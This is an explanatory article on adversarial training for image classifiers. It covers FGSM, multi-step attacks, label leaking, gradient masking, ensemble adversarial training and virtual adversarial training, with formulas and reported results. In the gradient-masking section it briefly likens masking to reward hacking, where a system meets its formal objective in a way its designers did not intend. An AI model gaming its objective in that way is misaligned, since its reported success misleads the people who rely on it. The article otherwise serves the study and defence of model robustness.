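# Adversarial training: defending models by training them on adversarial examples

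## What adversarial examples are and how they enter training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer alters some inputs so that the model gets them wrong, then trains it to answer them correctly. These deliberately altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the changes are often too small for a person to notice. The method began with image classifiers in 2013 and has since spread to language models and the AI agents built on them.

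Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the problem is older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it back to at least 2004, when two groups of researchers found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. NIST also credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering how to find such examples efficiently, independently of Szegedy's group and in the same year.

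The word "adversarial" also names methods in which two networks compete, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs) and domain-adversarial training. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Domain-adversarial training sets up a similar contest over a model's internal features. Training on adversarial examples is different from both. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) warn students not to confuse it with GANs.

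### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each class. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel; a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The numbers usually range from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as $F(x) = y$, where each $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the $y_i$ sum to 1. A last step called the softmax turns the network's raw scores into these probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

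The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a network gives "pig" a probability of 0.91 for a picture of a pig, the loss is about 0.09. If it gives "pig" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, written together as $\theta$. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

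An attack uses the same machinery on the other argument of the function. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels this gradient has 3,072 entries, each of which gives the effect on the loss of making one colour value of one pixel slightly brighter. Mądry and colleagues write the two problems in parallel:

$$\text{training: } \min_\theta \ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

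Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the change to the input, called the perturbation, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can make. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps.

Cross-entropy needs a correct label. Some forms of adversarial training instead compare two predictions with each other, such as a model's outputs on the same image before and after a perturbation. The common tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, include in their list of usual loss functions. For two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

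$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model with two classes outputs (0.9, 0.1) on the original image. The divergence is about 0.23 if the perturbed image yields (0.6, 0.4) and about 1.76 if it yields (0.1, 0.9). The order matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first case gives 0.31. When $p$ puts all its probability on one class, the formula reduces to the cross-entropy for that class. Otherwise it involves no label, so a developer can use it on unlabelled images.

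### How small the changes are

Slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, show a standard illustration. A classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added, it labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, though the picture looks unchanged to a person. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered a varied set of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had labelled correctly, and it labelled them all "ostrich".

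The same experiments show that these networks handle random noise far better than adversarial changes. When the group added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero. This happens because the network is sensitive to particular directions of change, and random noise almost never lines up with one of them. An attacker who has the input gradient can find such a direction immediately.

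### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, such a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

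An attacker's goal varies with the setting. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as success, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Restricting an attacker to black-box access gives only limited protection, because the attacker can still estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target.

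Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

The attacker's capabilities are where most of the mathematics comes in. If there were no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the pig with an actual airliner, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and require the size of $\delta$ to stay at or below it. Two measures of size, or norms, are by far the most common:

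$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

The most common budget in this field is an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels in either direction. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. That change is hard to see, but the attacker can choose a different shift for each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image.

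An $L_2$ budget differs because the attacker can concentrate it on a few values. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker could change one value by about 127 levels and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 by a little over two levels each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standard benchmark for robust image classifiers, uses both budgets for small colour images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for larger photographs.

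These budgets stand in for the requirement that the correct answer not change, which is harder to define. Croce's group use thresholds from the literature that should leave the true label intact. The norms are still a crude substitute. Rotating a picture slightly can produce a large change in either norm, and someone disguising a malicious program does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Success under it gives much less assurance about how a model will perform against those attackers.

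### Measuring robustness

Four collections of labelled images account for most of the early experiments:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, 784 pixels each; Ye and Bors (2024), in *MNIST and SVHN datasets*, count 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of digits from real-world scenes, 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
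- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, of which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet contains larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in its usual form.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker then finds perturbations within a budget of 8/255 that make it mislabel 550 of those 900, it still labels 350 of the 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 35%. The 100 images it already got wrong count as failures because a change of zero is also within the budget.

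If a second attacker with a better method then breaks 50 of the remaining 350, robust accuracy drops to 30%, although the model hasn't changed. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no allowed perturbation causes an error, and computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound, as Croce and colleagues stress, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Their benchmark runs a fixed set of four strong attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous attacks failed to break.

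The public RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows how far apart clean and robust accuracy can be. A network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

### The training loop

Most versions of adversarial training share the same loop:

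1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the current weights fixed and search, within the budget, for the perturbation of each input that raises the loss most. This search is the inner maximisation.
3. Keep the correct labels, compute the loss on the perturbed inputs, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Go on to the next batch and run the attack again, now on the updated weights.

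Keeping the original label in step 3 lets the model learn the correct answer from an adversarial example. If the budget is small enough that a perturbed image of a pig still shows a pig, the developer knows the correct label without asking a human labeller. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compare the procedure to a learner that can request labels for new points, except that a rule copies each label from the nearest original point instead of a human supplying it.

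The adversarial training loop resembles data augmentation, which trains on randomly shifted or distorted copies of images. Augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst change the attack can find. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise instead of an attack, adding or subtracting the full $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM adversarial examples, only slightly better than the 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Random changes mostly cancel one another out, so they rarely give the network a harder input to learn from.

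A fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start of training becomes less effective as training proceeds, because each example exploits the weights as they were when the attacker computed the gradient. Each update changes the weights and therefore the input gradient, so the old perturbations no longer point in the worst direction. The network can learn to handle every example in the set while becoming vulnerable to new perturbations of the same images. Szegedy and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They made adversarial examples that fooled one small digit network every time, then tested them on a second, somewhat larger network. The second network misclassified only 6.6% of them, yet it was just as easy to fool with examples made for it. Two separate networks differ more than one network does from one update to the next, so this result overstates how fast examples lose their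 effect, but the differences add up over thousands of updates.

Szegedy's group therefore kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it during training. Each gradient step of an attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the search that Szegedy's group used was so slow that extensive experiments with adversarial training were impractical.

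## One-step adversarial examples in the training set, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. Solving that problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, which Carlini and Wagner write as

$$c\,\|r\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l), \qquad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

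The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards label $l$. The L-BFGS optimisation algorithm solved this for one value of $c$ at a time. An outer search tried different values to find the one that gave the closest adversarial image, so each image required a series of optimisation runs.

The group fed these images back into training to improve accuracy on ordinary images. A small MNIST digit classifier trained this way, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw the gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help much more than perturbing the input.

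### Why small changes add up

Szegedy's group suspected that adversarial examples are rare but scattered so densely through the space of images that one lies close to almost any image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that neural networks behave too much like linear functions.

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of its inputs. Take two inputs with weights $w = (3, -4)$ and let the attacker change each input by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The worst change raises the first input by 0.1, because its weight is positive, and lowers the second by 0.1, because its weight is negative. The score rises by $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. In general the best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and it moves the score by

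$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. Here $m$ is 3.5 and $n$ is 2, which gives 0.7 again.

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits each input separately, so it doesn't depend on the number of inputs $n$, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and weights of the same average size, the same change of 0.1 per pixel moves the score by 274. If every weight has size 3.5, adding or subtracting 0.1 at random typically moves the score by only about 9.8, which is 28 times less. That ratio is the square root of $n$, so the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image.

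Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow's group therefore treated the loss $J$ as linear around the image and applied the same rule to its gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation per image, while L-BFGS needs many. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of the resulting images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

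The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation, and the group offered more evidence. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient's sign, the network's raw scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches instead of isolated pockets. They also compared a deep network with a shallow, nearly linear classifier on adversarial examples made for the deep one. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This helps explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, since models trained on the same task end up with similar weights and can be fooled by changes in similar directions. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, as attacks on the whole ensemble still caused 91.1% error. The group acknowledged that linearity doesn't account for every mistake that transfers.

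### Training with the fast gradient sign method

The cheap attack made it practical to generate new adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow's group trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss:

$$\alpha\, J(x) + (1-\alpha)\, J(x_{\text{adv}}),$$

where both terms use the current weights and the correct label.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 as a first guess and never felt the need to tune it. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still give 0.5 as the general choice.

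For a linear classifier with two classes, one can see exactly what this does. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the score $s = w \cdot x + b$. The ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which is small when the score has the right sign and is large in size. The worst perturbation reduces $ys$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the adversarial loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - ys}\big).$$

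In the two-input example, an image with $ys = 0.5$ has an ordinary loss of 0.47. The attack lowers $ys$ to $-0.2$, which flips the prediction and raises the loss to 0.80. Training can lower the adversarial loss by shrinking the weights or by making $ys$ much larger than 0.7. Once $ys$ is that large, the extra term has little effect on the loss, whereas a plain penalty on $\|w\|_1$ applies however safe the prediction is. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, while a plain penalty a hundredth as strong on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data.

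Adversarial training lowered the MNIST test error of a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) trained with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it over five runs. Adversarial training also reduced the error on FGSM adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the examples the adversarially trained network misclassified, its average confidence was 81.4%.

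Adversarial examples made using the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made using the trained network itself. This is odd because an attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Researchers didn't understand the significance of this gap until three years later.

MNIST is also unusually easy to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, note that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1. They rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network trained without adversarial examples, and its error was at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They knew of no comparably simple defense for photographs.

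### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier. Each training batch held 32 images, and they replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions. Mixing the two kinds in one batch mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations according to the statistics of the current batch. Their loss was

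$$\frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adv}} L(x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right),$$

with $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. The adversarial half of the batch thus carried about 23% of the total weight. They drew a new budget at random for each image, up to 16 of the 256 brightness levels, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

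At this scale, the network trained with FGSM unexpectedly labelled more FGSM images correctly (88.7%, with a budget of 8 levels) than unaltered images (76.6%).

Kurakin and his co-authors called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single signed step is so simple that the pattern it adds depends on the label in a regular way. The network learned to predict the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns were more varied. Kurakin and his co-authors also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST classifier, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

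Their remedy was to aim the single step at the class the network considers least likely, $y_{\text{LL}}$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{LL}})\big).$$

For evaluation, they also suggest using the network's own predicted label, or comparing its full predictions before and after the change, as virtual adversarial training does.

Least-likely-class training raised accuracy under the same one-step attack at 16 levels from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. A deeper network was slightly more accurate on both measures, and widening the network also further narrowed the gap between clean and one-step adversarial accuracy.

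Multi-step attacks undid nearly all of this improvement. When the attacker repeated the least-likely-class step 20 times, moving each pixel one level per step and keeping it within 16 levels of its original value, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the network without adversarial training. Under a second multi-step attack, which repeated FGSM, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, below the ordinary network's 25.9%. Training on multi-step examples took a lot of computation and did not help in the group's experiments, and the researchers wondered whether much larger models would be needed.

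They did find, however, that multi-step adversarial examples transferred poorly between models. With two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting weights, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other, compared with 13% for the multi-step least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step examples, which the trained network seemed able to handle.

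### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this reassurance was wrong. They tested the same adversarially trained Inception v3 on one-step examples made on a different, undefended network, Inception v4. These caused 36.3% error, compared with 26.6% for one-step examples made using the trained network's own weights. The 2014 MNIST experiment had shown the same oddity, but on a much smaller scale. Normally a network's own examples cause more error, as they did for an ordinary Inception v3, which had 69.6% error on its own examples and 43.8% on those made on Inception v4.

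The explanation lies in what one-step training asks for. The developer wants a low loss on the worst perturbation within the budget, but the training program measures the loss only at the point that one gradient step reaches. A network can make that measured loss small by becoming robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. It can also do so by bending its loss surface near each training image until the gradient there no longer points towards the dangerous perturbations:

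$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta).$$

Suppose an attacker may shift one pixel by up to 8 levels. The loss rises from 0.1 when the pixel is 8 levels darker to 3.0 when it is 8 levels brighter, except right around the original value, where it falls slightly as the pixel brightens. FGSM uses only the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 8 levels and reaches a loss of 0.1. The model is therefore never trained on the brighter pixel, where the loss is still 3.0.

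This is gradient masking, which Tramèr's group compare to reward hacking, where a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. They measured it by comparing the loss after one step with the loss a multi-step attack could find. One step reached 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in directions unhelpful to the attacker.

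Two further experiments rule out the milder reading that the network had merely memorised the training attack. One-step examples made on the trained Inception v3 were weak against other networks too, causing 31.1% error on Inception v4, where examples from an ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2%. Training had degraded the attack itself. The group then built a new attack that first takes a small random step, to get away from the distorted region, and only then computes the gradient:

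$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big),$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. In its least-likely-class form, with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, this raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% at the cost of one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%. For the first step, a random direction served the attacker better than the network's own gradient.

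Training with the random step did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way correctly labelled over 90% of the randomised one-step examples but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. Zhao and colleagues list a related failure, catastrophic overfitting, as one of the field's four main challenges.

### Adversarial examples from other models

Gradient masking is possible because the network being trained also determines how strong its training examples are. As a remedy, Tramèr's group proposed ensemble adversarial training, which also uses examples computed on a few other networks. These networks are trained beforehand, and their weights stay fixed. For each batch, the training program randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and computes the adversarial examples on it. The current network cannot weaken the examples computed on the fixed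 networks by distorting its own gradients.

Each batch can take less computation than in standard one-step training, because the developer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance. But training took longer overall, with Inception v3 needing 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 before.

To test black-box robustness, the group made adversarial examples on three networks not used in training. They used several one-step and multi-step attacks with a budget of 16 levels and recorded the highest error that any attack caused. The fixed set in these runs contained two networks.

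| Network and training | Error on unaltered images | Error under white-box one-step attack | Highest error from transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
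| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the error from transferred attacks for both networks, but it slightly reduced their accuracy on unaltered images and made them somewhat less resistant to white-box one-step attacks. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 run barely changed the transferred error (33.4%), which suggests that most of the benefit came from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and little from variety among the fixed networks. Masking also decreased, with one step now reaching 13% of the multi-step loss with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. But the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the earlier one against white-box multi-step attacks.

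The method had an early public success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, in which some teams submitted attacks and others defences. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. Its makers then released it, and most of the final entries built on it. The final winner, which added a step to remove adversarial noise, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

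The winning attacks in the same contest showed the limits of the defence. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) aimed to make multi-step examples transfer. Their attack keeps a running total of the gradients from all its steps and follows the sign of that total, which steadies its direction and makes it less likely to exploit a quirk of one network. They attacked six networks at once by averaging their raw scores, then tested the examples on a seventh, holding out each of three ensemble-trained networks in turn. With a budget of 16 levels, the examples fooled the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 37.6% and 40.3% of the time, and Inception ResNet v2 23.3% of the time. Without the running total, the rates were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%. The attack had an advantage in these tests, since two of the six source networks were also ensemble-trained.

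Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, managed without that help. They observed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted pixel by pixel to an ordinary network's gradient is in the wrong places to fool a defended one. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image, which they could approximate with little computation by blurring the gradient. Using four ordinary networks as sources and the same budget of 16 levels, their best attack made the three ensemble-trained networks misclassify 84.8%, 82.7% and 78.0% of images.

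The last of those networks is the Inception ResNet v2 for which Tramèr's group had measured an error of at most 27.0% on transferred adversarial examples. Such an outcome was consistent with their theoretical argument, which bounded the error only against future attackers not much stronger, on average, than the fixed networks used in training. They had also named another way to avoid gradient masking, which was to train on a stronger, multi-step attack, though this required much more computation.

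## Virtual adversarial training without labels, from 2015

One-step adversarial training needs the correct label for every image. Labelling takes time and money, and developers often have a few thousand labelled images and far more unlabelled ones. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) asked how to find the worst direction for an unlabelled image.

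They used the model's current prediction as a "virtual" label in place of the missing one, so they called the method virtual adversarial training (VAT). If a model gives an unlabelled picture a 70% probability of showing a cat, the training program searches for the small change to the picture that shifts the model's probabilities most, then trains the model to keep them steady under that change. They meant VAT to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, especially in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training data have labels.

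### Local distributional smoothness

Write $p(\cdot\,|\,x,\theta)$ for the class probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives for an input $x$, and $\hat\theta$ for the current weights, held fixed. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the change, within an $L_2$ budget, that moves the prediction furthest as measured by the KL divergence:

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\,|\,x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+r,\hat\theta)\,\big].$$

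The local distributional smoothness (LDS) of the model at $x$ is the divergence that this perturbation causes:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\,|\,x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\,\big].$$

The 2015 definition had a minus sign in front, so a higher value meant a smoother model. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues dropped the sign in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), so in their definition above, a lower value is better.

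The full objective adds the average LDS over all $N_l$ labelled and $N_u$ unlabelled inputs to the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the labelled ones:

$$\ell(\text{labelled data},\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{x}\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta).$$

Only the first term uses labels. The group kept $\alpha$ at 1 in all their benchmark runs, so $\varepsilon$ was the only number specific to VAT that they had to tune.

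Training changes the weights only through the prediction on the perturbed input. The prediction on the original input uses $\hat\theta$ and serves as a fixed target. Training also holds $r_{\text{vadv}}$ fixed, although it would change slightly with the weights. In 2015 the group tried to include that dependence, but the derivative was so volatile that the penalty stopped working well.

A steady prediction can still be wrong, so VAT improves accuracy only if inputs that lie close together usually belong to the same class. When they do, the unlabelled data show where the groups of similar inputs are. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane and eight labelled ones. Early in training, the boundary between the two classes ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was high for the points beside it. Lowering the penalty moved the boundary into the gaps between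 clusters, until the model gave the rest of each cluster the same class as its labelled points.

### Finding the worst direction with one extra gradient

FGSM can't find $r_{\text{vadv}}$ because the gradient it uses, that of the loss at the original image, is zero here. The loss is the divergence $D(r)$, which is never negative and equals zero at $r = 0$, where the two predictions being compared are identical. $D$ therefore has a minimum at $r = 0$, so its gradient there is zero.

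The first useful information is in the curvature. A second-order Taylor expansion around $r=0$ gives

$$D(r) \approx D(0) + \nabla D(0)^{\top} r + \tfrac12 r^{\top} H r = \tfrac12 r^{\top} H r,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to the input. The quantity $r^\top H r$ is largest, for a given length of $r$, when $r$ points along the dominant eigenvector $u$, the direction that $H$ stretches most. If $\lambda_1$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, the best perturbation is $\varepsilon u$ and the penalty is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$. For small budgets, then, the strength of the regularisation depends only on the product $\alpha\varepsilon^2$, which is why tuning one of the two numbers was enough.

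For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $H$ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, which is over nine million entries per image. The time needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. VAT avoids this computation with two standard approximations.

Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector $u$ by repeatedly multiplying a random unit vector $d$ by $H$. The vector $d$ is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales each part by its own eigenvalue, so the part along $u$ grows fastest. If $\lambda_1$ is ten times the second eigenvalue, each multiplication increases the ratio of the part along $u$ to the part along the second eigenvector tenfold. After each multiplication, the program rescales the result to length 1.

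A finite difference then supplies the product $Hd$ without $H$ itself. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the input moves, so the program can take a tiny step $\xi d$ and see how far the gradient has changed:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The second gradient drops out because it is zero. The group used $\xi = 10^{-6}$, and the division by $\xi$ makes no difference once the program rescales the vector. With one iteration, a training step runs as follows:

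1. Draw a random unit vector $d$ for each input, labelled or not.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the divergence $D$ with respect to $r$, at $r = \xi d$.
3. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$.
4. Compute the divergence between the original prediction, held fixed, and the prediction at $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$.
5. Add $\alpha$ times the average divergence to the loss on the labelled inputs, and update the weights.

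The pseudocode in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor $\varepsilon$ in step 3, though the derivation includes it.

With $K$ power iterations, each update needs $K+2$ backpropagations: $K$ for the search, one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. Training with one iteration takes at most about three times the usual computation. More iterations did not help in the group's tests. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second, and warn that other models or data may need more iterations.

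### A worked case with two classes

For a linear classifier with two classes, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class, computed from the score $w\cdot x + b$. The Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}.$$

Take $w = (3, 4)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an input exactly on the decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$:

$$H = 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12\\ 12 & 16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

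If the random start is $d = (1, 0)$, then $Hd = (2.25, 3)$, which has length 3.75. Rescaling to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of $w$, so one iteration finds the exact answer. The perturbation is $(0.06, 0.08)$, which raises the score by 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to about 0.62.

The penalty follows from the formula that Miyato and colleagues derived for this case in 2015:

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2 = \tfrac12 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 \times 25 \approx 0.031.$$

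For an input that the model classifies with 99% confidence, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099 and the penalty falls to about 0.001. With the same budget and weights, the penalty is 25 times larger at the boundary, and the resulting push on the score is about 19 times larger. VAT therefore mostly affects inputs near the boundary, which is how it moved the boundary out of the clusters in the two-dimensional demonstration.

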